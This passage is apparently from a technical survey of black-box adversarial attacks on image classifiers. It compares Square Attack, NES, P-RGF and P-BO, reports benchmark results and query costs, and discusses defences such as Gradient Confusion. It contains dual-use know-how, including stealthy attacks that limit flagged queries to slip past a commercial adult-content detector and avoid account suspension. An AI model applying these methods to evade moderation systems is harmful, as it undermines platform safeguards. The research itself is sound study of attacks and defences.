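3. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random and give every pixel in the square that shift.
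4. Query the new image. Keep the square if the loss has improved, and otherwise restore what was there before.
5. Return to step 2 until the label changes.

In a run of 10,000 steps, Square Attack halves the area of its squares after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. If each square first covers 5% of the image, about 20 cover it all, so with three colour channels the attacker starts with roughly 60 signs to choose. After 1,000 steps, there are about 960. The search therefore starts with few dimensions and gains more only if the coarse pattern has not fooled the model.

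Square Attack keeps every colour value at one end of the range allowed by the ℓ∞ budget, except where it clips to valid pixel values. If the loss is nearly linear, the best perturbation within that budget also has every value at one end. NES uses 50 or 100 queries to estimate a direction before it moves the image, while Square Attack can move it after every query.

The attack also compares images that differ by up to 2ε across a whole square, so the loss changes much more than it does over the tiny steps of a finite difference. Rounding the scores should therefore harm the attack less. For the same reason, *Square Attack* describes the method as unaffected by gradient masking, in which a defence makes the local gradient useless without removing nearby adversarial examples.

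### What its convergence result covers

Suppose an attacker minimises a function f with smoothness constant L by trying a random change δ and keeping it only if f falls. If δ and −δ are equally likely, smoothness gives

expected decrease ≥ ½ E|∇f(x)·δ| − (L/2) E‖δ‖²

The first term is positive because the attacker keeps only the changes that help. The convergence result in *Square Attack* assumes that E|∇f(x)·δ| is at least a fixed fraction of the gradient's norm, whichever way the gradient points. Under this assumption, the smallest expected gradient norm after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

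That rate depends on the dimension d only through the fixed fraction. If δ is a random direction across the whole image, its typical overlap with the gradient is proportional to 1/√d. With the best step length, the guaranteed decrease is 1/(2πd) of what a true gradient step guarantees. For Inception-v3, matching one gradient step would take about 1.7 million queries, compared with about 268,200 slope measurements for RGF. By this bound, random search does worse than RGF because it discards the size of the slope.

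Square Attack itself doesn't satisfy the assumption. If the slopes alternate in sign in a checkerboard pattern across the pixels, they cancel over any square with an even side, and the attack makes no first-order progress. A variant that draws a separate sign for each pixel in the square does satisfy the assumption, but the squared cosine between its changes and the gradient averages only 1/d, the same as for a random direction.

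Real gradients are less awkward than the chessboard, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. Suppose a square contains 5% of the gradient's squared length, and 1% of that share is constant within each colour channel. A uniform shift of the square then has an average squared cosine of 0.05 × 0.01 / 3, or about 0.00017. On Inception-v3, one query with such a shift is worth about 45 random directions. However, the proof covers the variant that lacks this advantage.

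### Modelling the loss from past queries

Unlike Square Attack, which discards the loss measured for each rejected square, Bayesian optimisation uses all its measurements in a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the unknown loss as a random function. A kernel k specifies how strongly the losses of two images are correlated, with closer images more strongly correlated. After some queries, the model gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x) for the loss of any image x.

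The attacker next queries the image with the largest μ(x) + βs(x), where β is a positive constant. The first term favours images with a high predicted loss, and the second favours images whose predicted loss is uncertain. Maximising this sum takes computation but no queries to the target.

An ordinary Gaussian process starts from a mean of zero everywhere. Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, start from a surrogate's loss instead. In their attack, P-BO, f is the target's loss, which the attacker now wants to increase, and f′ is the surrogate's. The predicted mean is

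μ(x) = λf′(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − λy′)

Here y and y′ are the target's and the surrogate's losses on the images queried so far. K contains the kernel's values for all pairs of those images, k(x) contains its values between x and each of them, and λ is the weight on the surrogate. The second term corrects the surrogate's prediction using the errors observed on the queried images.

P-RGF uses only the surrogate's gradient at the current image, whereas P-BO can use the surrogate's loss anywhere within the perturbation budget, even far from images already tried. P-BO starts each attack with ten random queries, then repeatedly refits its model, runs 50 steps of projected gradient ascent to find the next image, and queries it.

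### The regret bound and the weight on the surrogate

The regret of a query is the gap between its loss and the highest loss within the budget. With λ = 1, the total regret R_T over T queries satisfies

R_T ≤ ‖f − f′‖ₖ · √( 8Tγ_T / ln(1 + σ⁻²) )

The norm ‖·‖ₖ depends on the kernel and is larger for functions that vary more sharply. σ² is the model's noise variance, although the target's answers are exact. γ_T is the most information that T queries could provide. The theorem also sets β to ‖f − f′‖ₖ, which an attacker cannot know, but in practice β is set to 3.

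The smallest regret is at most R_T/T, so the bound limits how far the best query falls short of the optimum. For ordinary Bayesian optimisation, ‖f‖ₖ replaces ‖f − f′‖ₖ. A perfect surrogate would reduce the bound to zero, and a bad one makes it looser than having no surrogate. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with two linear losses of equal steepness, where the surrogate improves the bound only if the cosine between the two gradients is above 0.5. P-RGF, by contrast, relies on the surrogate alone once the cosine reaches 0.0192 on Inception-v3.

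The weight λ solves the problem in principle. The norm ‖f − λf′‖ₖ is smallest at some λ*, where it can't exceed ‖f‖ₖ, so the best weight never worsens the bound. The attacker doesn't know f and has to estimate λ* from the queries, by choosing the λ that minimises

(y − λy′)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − λy′)

This is a regression of the target's losses on the surrogate's. The estimate can be poor at first, because a few losses provide little information about the whole function.

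The squared norm is a parabola in λ with its lowest point at λ*, so full weight beats zero weight only if λ* is above one half. At the fifth iteration, λ* was about 0.8 for the CIFAR-10 targets and 0.4 for the ImageNet targets. The theory therefore predicts that full weight should beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation on CIFAR-10 and lose to it on ImageNet. The ℓ∞ results matched this prediction in both success rate and queries averaged over all images, except for a tie in success rate on one CIFAR-10 target.

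The bound is much less informative about the number of queries. The kernel's initial length scale is √d, which gives two random corners of the ℓ∞ budget a correlation of about 0.32. The loss at each new corner therefore still adds substantial information, and γ_T grows almost in proportion to T while T is much smaller than d. For a thousand queries on Inception-v3, the bound on the average regret is still between about 1.65 and 2 times ‖f − f′‖ₖ.

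An attacker can get nearly the same guarantee with one query. The surrogate's loss and the target's loss differ by at most ‖f − f′‖ₖ at any image, so the image that maximises the surrogate's loss has a regret of at most 2‖f − f′‖ₖ on the target. The theorem explains when a surrogate helps, but it would not have predicted success within a hundred queries.

### Measured counts

Cheng and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images in the untargeted ℓ∞ setting, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit of 1,000 queries. MobileNet-v2 is a small convolutional network and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. The table gives success rates and, for successful attacks, the mean number of queries. "Reduced" marks attacks that search a smaller space and enlarge the result.

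| Attack | Inception-v3 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 53.6%, 348 | 61.5%, 320 | 41.4%, 339 |
| Square Attack | 76.8%, 194 | 97.8%, 95 | 71.0%, 188 |
| P-RGF | 72.9%, 186 | 84.9%, 159 | 52.7%, 222 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 89.2%, 169 | 97.8%, 133 | 77.5%, 219 |
| P-BO, λ = 1 | 60.8%, 186 | 78.7%, 136 | 43.9%, 223 |
| P-BO, fitted λ | 91.4%, 115 | 98.7%, 95 | 83.6%, 189 |
| Bayesian optimisation, reduced | 94.1%, 104 | 98.2%, 102 | 86.7%, 170 |
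| P-BO, fitted λ, reduced | 94.4%, 81 | 98.8%, 94 | 88.2%, 148 |

Neither Square Attack nor ordinary Bayesian optimisation uses a surrogate, yet both succeeded more often than P-RGF on all three targets. Reducing the search space gave much of the benefit of a surrogate. On Inception-v3, with each failure counted as 1,000 queries, ordinary Bayesian optimisation averaged about 259 queries and P-BO, which adds a surrogate, averaged 191. In the reduced space they averaged 157 and 132.

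P-BO was less sensitive to the choice of surrogate than the hard-label attacks in the previous section. Against ViT-B/16, replacing ResNet-152 with a Swin Transformer raised the reduced version's success rate from 88.2% to 90.4% and left the mean query count almost unchanged at 152. With λ fixed at 1, the same replacement raised the success rate from 67.5% to 76.4%. Much of the stability therefore comes from fitting λ.

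On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, P-BO fooled ResNet-50 on every image, using a mean of 15 queries, compared with 83 for ordinary Bayesian optimisation, 55 for P-RGF and 206 for Square Attack. P-BO's median was 11 and its first ten queries are random, so at least half the attacks had succeeded by the first query selected using the model. A pure transfer attack would probably have succeeded on many of these images in a query or two.

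In an ablation on ImageNet, Cheng and colleagues separated those easy cases from the rest by repeatedly maximising the surrogate's loss and sending the results to the target, without using its outputs to guide later attempts. Against Inception-v3, this succeeded on 39.8% of images with a median of 2 queries. The full method, in the same reduced space, succeeded on 94.4% with a median of 45, so feedback from the target was essential for most images.

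That finding doesn't extend to every attack that uses a surrogate. *TransferBench* evaluated transfer attacks that combine several surrogates, including some attacks that also query the target to refine the result. Across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these queries helped little or not at all, and the attacks performed poorly on the harder combinations of surrogate and target.

Adversarial training lowered success rates much more than it raised query counts. Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, P-BO succeeded on 36.2% of images with a mean of 27 queries, while Square Attack succeeded on 13.2% with a mean of 340. P-BO's surrogate was also adversarially trained. When Cheng and colleagues used an adversarially trained surrogate against an ordinary ResNet-50, P-BO's mean rose from 15 queries to 66, still below the mean of 83 without a surrogate.

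P-BO also worked on vision-language models that caption images. The attacker tried to make the caption leave out the main object, using another such model, MiniGPT-4, as the surrogate. Against InstructBLIP, P-BO succeeded on 95.8% of 120 images with a mean of 13 queries. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation succeeded on 68.3% with 96 queries, and P-RGF on 54.2% with 358. The ℓ∞ budget was 16/255, twice the budget used for CIFAR-10.

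### Many attacks under one protocol

P-BO's designers ran these comparisons themselves. *BlackboxBench* is a more independent test, although it includes neither Bayesian optimisation nor P-BO. In it, Zheng and colleagues tested every score-based attack on the same 1,000 ImageNet images with the same perturbation budgets, 0.03 in ℓ∞ and 3 in ℓ2, and allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

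The 16 attacks fall into three families. Random-search attacks, including Square Attack, try random changes and keep the ones that help. Gradient-estimation attacks include NES, Bandits and SignHunter, which estimates the gradient's signs. Combination attacks, such as P-RGF, use a surrogate model as well as queries. The combination attacks needed the fewest queries, with MCG the best of them and P-RGF close behind. Square Attack was the best random-search attack, and SignHunter was the best gradient-estimation attack.

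MCG trains a generator that produces a perturbation for each image. The training needs extra data, which the query count leaves out.

The advantage of a surrogate was clearest at moderate perturbation budgets. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, MCG and Square Attack had the highest success rates, both 31%. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of images, while every other attack succeeded on all of them. Benchmarks with a large budget can therefore distinguish attacks only by their query counts.

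Zheng and colleagues also compared target models by dividing each attack's mean query count by its success rate. For most attacks, this ratio was highest on ViT-B/16 and the recent convolutional network ConvNeXt-T, and lower on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception-v3 was about as hard as the newer models for some attacks, including Bandits. So the older classifiers that many papers use as targets are mostly easier to attack.

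Attacks that use surrogates still did best against defended models. In targeted ℓ∞ attacks, MCG had the highest success rate and needed the fewest queries under every defence tested. Its success rate was only 10% to 15% lower than against an undefended ResNet-50. Adversarial training mainly reduced success rates, while adding random noise to each input mainly raised the number of queries.

In the hard-label setting, the CISA attack, which also uses a surrogate, did best on undefended models. OPT and Sign-OPT often failed completely against the defences in targeted attacks, while two random-search attacks, SFA and RayS, succeeded on more than 70% of images. Prior-OPT is built on Sign-OPT, so a better prior may be improving a search method that is weak against defences.

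The two comparisons disagree about Square Attack and P-RGF. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng and colleagues rank P-RGF higher, but in the P-BO experiments Square Attack succeeded more often on all three ImageNet targets. The choice of target and the query limit may have contributed. The *BlackboxBench* ranking comes mainly from ResNet-50, the target on which a ResNet surrogate had helped P-RGF most in its original test. The P-BO experiments stopped at 1,000 queries instead of 10,000, which favours attacks that make progress early.

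### Four different counts for NES

Differences between separate papers are larger still. Under ℓ2 on Inception-v3, *Prior Convictions* reports that NES averaged 2,938 queries and succeeded on 65.6% of images. The 2019 P-RGF paper reports 1,718 queries and 95.5% for the same attack. Both papers allowed 10,000 queries and averaged queries only over successful attacks, so neither the query budget nor the averaging explains the difference.

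The larger perturbation budget in the P-RGF paper, 16.4 compared with the typical 4 in *Prior Convictions*, probably explains most of the difference. In the linear model used earlier for NES, 10,000 queries measure 5,000 random directions, which together have a cosine of about 0.14 with the gradient. The attack can therefore reach a decision boundary about 0.55 away with a budget of 4, or 2.2 away with a budget of 16.4. The mean white-box distance in the ZOO experiments was 0.37, so many images could have boundaries more than 0.55 away, but very few would have boundaries more than 2.2 away.

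The extra successes also make the reduction in queries look smaller, because they are on harder images and raise the mean. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries gives averages of about 5,370 and 2,090, a ratio of 2.6 instead of 1.7.

The papers also used different sets of images, 10,000 in one and 1,000 in the other, but this probably matters little. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, with one image per class. Average results varied only slightly between sets and the ranking of attacks stayed the same, although results for individual images varied a great deal.

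Step settings may explain some of the remaining difference. In the P-RGF paper, plain random search took longer steps than NES did in *Prior Convictions* and used more queries per step. If NES had similar settings in the P-RGF paper, it took far fewer but longer steps, which only a large perturbation budget allows.

Under ℓ∞, the query budget matters more. *Prior Convictions* reports a mean of 1,735 queries and a success rate of 77.8% for NES on Inception-v3, while the P-BO paper reports 348 and 53.6%. The two means aren't directly comparable, because the P-BO experiment stopped at 1,000 queries and its mean leaves out any attack that would have needed more. Nearly all the NES medians in the P-BO experiments were 255 or 306 queries, both multiples of 51, so NES apparently used 51 queries per step and could take only 19 steps within the budget.

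*Back in Black* warned in 2021 about mismatched query budgets. Four mean query counts for NES on the same classifier range from 348 to 2,938, so a comparison that ignores this warning depends on which mean is chosen.

### Why these attacks don't contradict the lower bounds

The lower bounds for convex functions apply to any method that learns from function values, including Square Attack and Bayesian optimisation, whether or not it estimates a gradient. These two methods need few queries because an attacker doesn't have to find the minimum of the loss, and because image classifiers are not the worst case that the bounds describe.

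Square Attack needs little information from the model it attacks. At each step it uses only whether the loss improved, which is at most one bit. In the P-BO experiments, its successful attacks on Inception-v3 took a median of 100 queries, so the median attack used at most about 100 bits. Specifying the best sign for every colour value would take 268,203 bits. Successful perturbations must therefore be common enough among coarse random patterns for about a hundred yes-or-no answers to lead to one.

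A larger input can make an attack easier. Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet images to between 32 × 32 and 400 × 400 pixels and ran untargeted attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget per value. The attacks failed more often on the smaller images. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the decision boundary, which tends to be farther away when the attacker can move in fewer dimensions.

The fixed ℓ∞ budget also contributes, as in the NES comparison between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With a limit of 0.03 per value, the largest possible ℓ2 perturbation is about 1.7 for a 32 × 32 image and 20.8 for a 400 × 400 image.

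## Attacks on commercial services: what a query costs the attacker

Researchers who attack their own classifier can treat all queries as equal. Attackers of a commercial service have to consider the fee and waiting time for each query and, if the service exists to catch forbidden images, the risk that their account will be suspended. An attack that needs a few thousand queries can therefore be practical against one service but not another.

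### Google Cloud Vision in 2018

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues carried out a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, an image-labeling service, and described it as the first of its kind. The service returned up to ten labels per image, each with a confidence score. The scores did not add up to one, the number of labels varied between queries, and Google did not publish a list of the several thousand labels it used.

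The attack succeeded if the service gave the altered image the attackers' chosen label. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017), an earlier version of the work, shows one such image with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, twice the budget in the tests on Inception-v3. A single image shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it works or what it usually costs.

The tests on Inception-v3 give a better idea of the cost. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks with three levels of information.

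| What the attacker saw | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All class scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding all but the top score raised the median number of queries about fourfold. Hiding that score as well multiplied it by another 54, because the attack had to replace the score with a count of how often the label stayed the same under random noise. Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries, so hiding the scores now protects a service less than it did in 2018.

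### Fees and waiting times

Ilyas and colleagues also report that in 2018 the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) cite Twitter's limit of 2,400 posts a day, which restricts how fast an attack can run when each query is an upload to the site.

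The amounts below are multiplied out from those two figures and ignore Clarifai's free allowance. The third column assumes a service that answers one query per second. Prices and limits change, so the table shows only the order of magnitude.

| Queries | Fee | At one query per second | At 2,400 queries per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $1.20 | 8 minutes | 5 hours |
| 5,000 | $12 | 83 minutes | 2.1 days |
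| 50,000 | $120 | 14 hours | 21 days |

At this price, fees would rarely stop an attack on a single image. The median NES attack with full scores would cost about $28. ZOO's attempt to get a bagel classified as a grand piano took 3.9 million queries, which would cost about $9,400. Borrowing a surrogate's gradient reduced the mean number of queries on Inception-v3 from 1,309 to 745, which would save $1.35 per image. P-BO's mean of 13 queries against a captioning model would cost three cents.

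The waiting time also depends on whether an attack can send queries together. NES can send all 50 queries of a step at once, so its median of 231 steps could take under four minutes if each batch took a second. Square Attack has to wait for each answer before it can choose the next image. Sending queries together doesn't help under a daily limit, and the same NES attack would take almost five days.

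### When some queries cost more than others

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that counting all queries equally is wrong for services that look for forbidden content. They call a query flagged if the service classifies the image as forbidden. An ordinary query costs almost nothing, while a flagged one may lead to a warning or a suspended account. They write the attacker's cost as

cost = c₀ · (all queries) + c_f · (flagged queries)

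where c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_f is the extra cost of a flagged one.

They measured both counts for hard-label attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, treating each image's original class as the forbidden one. In every attack, at least half the queries were flagged. In the Boundary Attack, the earliest of them, 84% were flagged.

Much of this comes from binary search, which tests points on both sides of the decision boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the task to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. An attacker can start on the side the classifier accepts and approach the boundary in small steps, so that only the last query is flagged. With 10,000 possible positions, binary search takes about 13 queries, and about half of them are flagged. The step-by-step search takes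 up to 10,000 queries, but only one is flagged. A coarse search followed by a fine one takes up to 200 queries, and two are flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks around the step-by-step search and called the new versions stealthy. The table gives the median number of queries needed to bring the median ℓ2 perturbation down to 10. The totals for the stealthy versions are calculated from the published ratios, and the last two columns show the results of the cost formula with c₀ = 1.

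| Attack | All queries | Flagged | Cost if c_f = 1,000 | Cost if c_f = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 0.95 million | 9.5 million |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 1.5 million | 15.3 million |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 3.8 million | 38.4 million |
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 5.0 million | 49.8 million |
| Stealthy OPT | 1.7 million | 686 | 2.4 million | 8.5 million |
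| Stealthy HopSkipJump | 1.1 million | 611 | 1.7 million | 7.2 million |

OPT needs the most queries of the four original attacks, but its stealthy version has fewer queries flagged than HopSkipJump, the most economical of the four. Whether stealthy OPT is also cheaper depends on c_f, the cost of a flagged query. HopSkipJump is the cheapest attack until a flagged query costs as much as about 3,300 ordinary ones. Above that, its stealthy version is cheaper.

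Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from published moderation rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000. Meta, for instance, restricted an account for a day after seven violations but allowed 1,000 photos in an album. The break-even point falls inside that range, so we can't tell from the estimate which version is cheaper. One account posting 2,400 times a day would also need almost two years to send the queries for a single Stealthy OPT attack.

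The result is clearer under ℓ∞. RayS, a hard-label attack that flips the signs of the perturbation over whole rectangles, needed 328 queries to reach a median distance of 8/255, and 244 of them were flagged. By the published ratios, the stealthy version needs about 390 queries, of which 103 are flagged. A version with the coarse and fine search needs about 215, of which 138 are flagged, fewer of both than the original. This version saves queries by ending a search as soon as the new distance is clearly shorter than the old one.

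Debenedetti and colleagues also give a convergence argument for preferring OPT's exact distances to Sign-OPT's signs. For a model with d input values, the bound on flagged queries after T steps is of order T²/d for OPT with step-by-step searches and T²d for Sign-OPT. The bounds differ by a factor of d², which is more than 20 billion for ResNet-50, where d is 150,528. In the experiment, Stealthy OPT had 686 flagged queries and a stealthy version of Sign-OPT had about 844.

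The proof uses T/d random directions per step, so it needs at least 150,528 steps to allow even one direction. Stealthy OPT took at most 686, so the squared cosine is a better guide here. By the earlier calculation for Sign-OPT, 200 signs are about as useful as 128 exact slopes. About 100 of the sign queries would be flagged, compared with 128 for the slopes, so the two methods should end up fairly close.

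### A test on a commercial detector

Debenedetti and colleagues then ran both versions of RayS against an unnamed commercial detector of nudity and adult content. The detector rated each image from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as flagged. They used 200 ImageNet images that another classifier had confidently labelled unsafe. They say earlier hard-label tests on commercial services used only three to five images because queries were expensive.

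To reach a median ℓ∞ perturbation of 32/255, RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. Stealthy RayS needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues report that total queries increased by a factor of 1.21, but these counts give 1.38. Stealthy RayS sends 86 more queries to avoid 93 flags, so it is the better choice if avoiding a flag is worth about one extra query or more to the attacker. On a platform that restricts accounts after seven violations, they estimate that the attacker would need 12 accounts with Stealthy RayS instead of 25 with RayS.

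The detector was harder to fool than the research models. A perturbation of 32/255 is 2.5 times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and is visible, though the content stays recognisable. On the research models, Stealthy RayS had reached 8/255 with 103 to 181 flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect the image format is the reason. A real service accepts ordinary image files, in which the smallest change to a colour value is 1/255, or about 0.004. Rounding to the nearest 1/255 would erase most of the changes in the 0.001 probes that NES used on Inception-v3, and nearly all of ZOO's 0.0001 steps. An attack tested without rounding may therefore need more queries, or larger probes, on a real service.

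Counting flagged queries also changes how score-based attacks compare with hard-label attacks. An untargeted score-based attack starts from the original image and stops when the label changes, so every query except the last is flagged. An attack that succeeds after 200 queries has 199 flagged queries, more than Stealthy RayS had on any of the three research benchmarks. Debenedetti and colleagues also doubt that a security-critical service would return scores.

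Two later papers criticise the stealthy attacks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a service's defenders. If so, none of the ℓ2 attacks in the table would be safe for the attacker. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that stealthy attacks send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, so the unflagged queries make up most of the cost even though each is cheap. On ImageNet, Stealthy OPT sends about 240,000 unflagged queries per hundred flagged ones, but Stealthy RayS sends fewer than 300, so this objection applies mainly to the ℓ2 attacks. Services can also watch for long runs of similar images, flagged or not.

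### What it takes to have a surrogate

Obtaining a surrogate takes no effort in most experiments, because it and the target are both public classifiers trained on the same photographs. Suya and colleagues sorted attacks by how much the data behind the surrogate overlaps with the target's training data. They consider the case with no overlap closest to real services, which keep their training data secret. Of the surveyed score-based attacks that use a surrogate or outside data, only one allows for partial overlap and the rest assume complete overlap.

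Their survey contains no attack designed for someone with plenty of data from a different source than the target's, such as an attacker who has ImageNet and wants to fool a medical classifier. They call this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. Citing earlier work, they report that removing the overlap between the attacker's data and the target's training data can significantly reduce an attack's success.

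The surrogate and the service need corresponding classes as well as corresponding photographs, because the surrogate's gradient is computed from a loss that requires a label. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, while Google Cloud Vision had several thousand unpublished ones, so the attacker would first have to choose a surrogate class to match the service's label.

In the earlier tests of Prior-OPT on CLIP, the surrogates shared CLIP's classes but not its training data. The tests therefore support borrowing gradients from surrogates trained on different data, but they do not show how well this works when the classes differ.

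An attacker with no suitable surrogate could try to copy the target by training a model on its answers. Suya and colleagues cite a method that needs no data of its own but takes at least four million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. At Clarifai's old price, four million queries would cost $9,600. In tests by Dong and colleagues, plain random search averaged only 460 queries per image on CIFAR-10. Even if a perfect copy eliminated those queries, the attacker would have to use it on about 8,700 images to save as many queries as it took to train. Suya and colleagues point out that an attacker needs a copy with the same weaknesses as the target, which may be easier to obtain than one that gives the same answers everywhere.

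If good surrogates are available, the simplest way of using them can be the most effective. Suya and colleagues compared three attacks with the same four surrogates available. Square Attack, which doesn't use them, averaged 2,317 queries. ODS-RGF, which uses them to choose its search directions, averaged 1,242 and succeeded on 97.7% of images. The third attack crafted each image on the surrogates first and ran Square Attack only if that failed. It averaged 117 queries and succeeded on every image. If the failures took an average of 2,317 queries, about 95% of the images must have fooled the target on the first attempt.

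Such an attack moves much of the work to the attacker's own computer. Suya and colleagues argue that comparisons of attacks should count this computing time too. In targeted transfer attacks on DenseNet-201, another ImageNet classifier, one method's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when they let it run longer. Even the longer run took less time than 40 steps of a slower method. The attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, well before they reached their best results on the target, so the attacker could not use success on the surrogates to decide when to stop.

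A low query count can leave out a lot of preparation, as Song, Go and Jung (2026) show in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*. They allowed 100 queries per image. MCG, which trains a generator on surrogate models beforehand, fooled ResNet-50 on 82.6% of images, with a mean of about four queries per success. On MambaVision, a newer classifier of a different design, it succeeded on 20.9% of images, with a mean of 35.

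Their own attack uses no surrogate. A language model proposes realistic edits, such as different weather or a new background, and a nine-billion-parameter image editor makes them. The attack had the highest success rate on all eight classifiers tested. But every query requires a newly edited image, and the edits have no perturbation budget, so its query count can't be compared directly with those of the other attacks.

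### A defence that distorts the scores

A service can also make its answers less useful to an attacker by altering the scores it returns. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* proposes changing them so that the top class stays the same but the gradient an attacker infers points away from the true one.

The theory describes a randomised version. For each query, the attacker sees the true loss f with probability p and an altered loss f̃ otherwise. If the two queries in a finite difference receive different versions, the difference includes the gap between f and f̃. A gap of 0.01 and a probe of length 0.001 put an error of 10 into the measured slope. These errors cancel over many queries, and the average estimate is close to

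p · ∇f + (1 − p) · ∇f̃

Randomness adds noise that an attacker can average out by making more queries. The altered loss also adds a bias, which averaging does not remove.

The convergence bound for gradient-estimating attacks has the form

p · A + (1 − p) · M ≤ √( 4d³L₀⁵R · B / (ε′T) )

B = p + (1 − p)(L̃₀/L₀)² + 2p(1 − p)(ε/ε′)²

A is the average of ‖∇f‖² over T steps, and M is the average inner product of the two gradients. L₀ and L̃₀ are the fastest rates at which f and f̃ can change, and R is the perturbation budget. ε is the largest gap between f and f̃, and ε′ is the error from averaging the loss over nearby points.

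Suppose that p is one half, the gradients are at right angles, and both losses have the same maximum rate of change. To guarantee the same average gradient size, the bound then requires at least four times as many steps as it does without the defence. If ε is twice ε′, it requires 12 times as many.

But this is an upper bound on what the attacker needs. Raising the bound weakens the attacker's guarantee without proving that any attack becomes slower. The paper recommends letting p approach zero, where the limit on A becomes infinite and the guarantee disappears. At p = 0 the answers are no longer random, and the defence tested always returns the same altered scores for the same image.

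A second result covers attacks that try a random change and keep it if the loss improves. When p = 0 and steps are very short, the attacker misjudges at least θ/180 of the changes, where θ is the angle between the two gradients in degrees. For longer steps, the bound subtracts a term that grows with d, so it may be uninformative for Square Attack's large changes. On ten ImageNet images, the measured angles ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, with many near 50.

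At 50 degrees, the attacker would misjudge about 28% of changes. Most of these changes would have little effect, so if the loss were nearly linear, average progress would fall only to 64% of normal (the cosine of 50 degrees), and the attack would need about 1.6 times as many queries.

The measured effect was much larger. The table shows attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a limit of 1,000 queries. Each cell gives the success rate, the mean number of queries over successful attacks, and the mean over all images, counting each failure as 1,000 queries.

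| Attack | No defence | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits, ℓ2 | 82.7%, 546; 624 | 0.9%, 132; 992 |
| Bandits, ℓ∞ | 98.0%, 186; 202 | 28.1%, 99; 747 |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 | 87.8%, 466; 532 | 4.2%, 21; 959 |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 99.4%, 112; 118 | 30.7%, 11; 696 |
| SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 99.0%, 230; 238 | 14.5%, 72; 865 |

The mean over successes fell in every row because it leaves out the failures. Square Attack's successes under ℓ∞ took only 11 queries on average, so if it did not succeed almost at once, it usually failed. A steady slowdown by a factor of 1.6 would not produce that pattern. The altered loss may have false minima where the attack gets stuck, which the angle at a single point would not reveal.

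Gradient Confusion beat defences that rely on random noise in most of these tests. When noise was added to the input, for example, Square Attack succeeded 80.5% of the time under ℓ∞. On a vision transformer, another deterministic defence limited Square Attack to a 26.7% success rate, compared with 33.8% for Gradient Confusion.

The defence adds about 15% to the computing time and changes the scores that ordinary customers receive. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes to the class probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, more than the intended limit of 0.5.

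The paper also tested two attacks adapted to such defences. One averages ten answers to the same query, and the other reverses direction when progress stalls. On the vision transformer they succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images respectively, less often than the ordinary ℓ∞ Square Attack. Averaging cannot help against a deterministic defence, because all ten answers are the same and nine queries are wasted. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well an attacker who has studied this particular defence would do.

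None of the tested attacks used a surrogate. A pure transfer attack would work as well as before, because the defence cannot affect gradients computed on another model and does not change the target's labels. An attack such as P-RGF would lose some accuracy, because it uses the target's scores to decide how much weight to give the surrogate's gradient.

Gradient Confusion would not affect a hard-label attack, because it never changes the top class. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, the hard-label attack RayS reached a median perturbation of 8/255 on an undefended ResNet-50 after 328 queries. Gradient Confusion held Bandits, which relies on scores, to a 35.7% success rate on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with a larger perturbation limit of about 13/255 and up to 1,000 queries. An attacker facing this defence might therefore do better by ignoring the scores.
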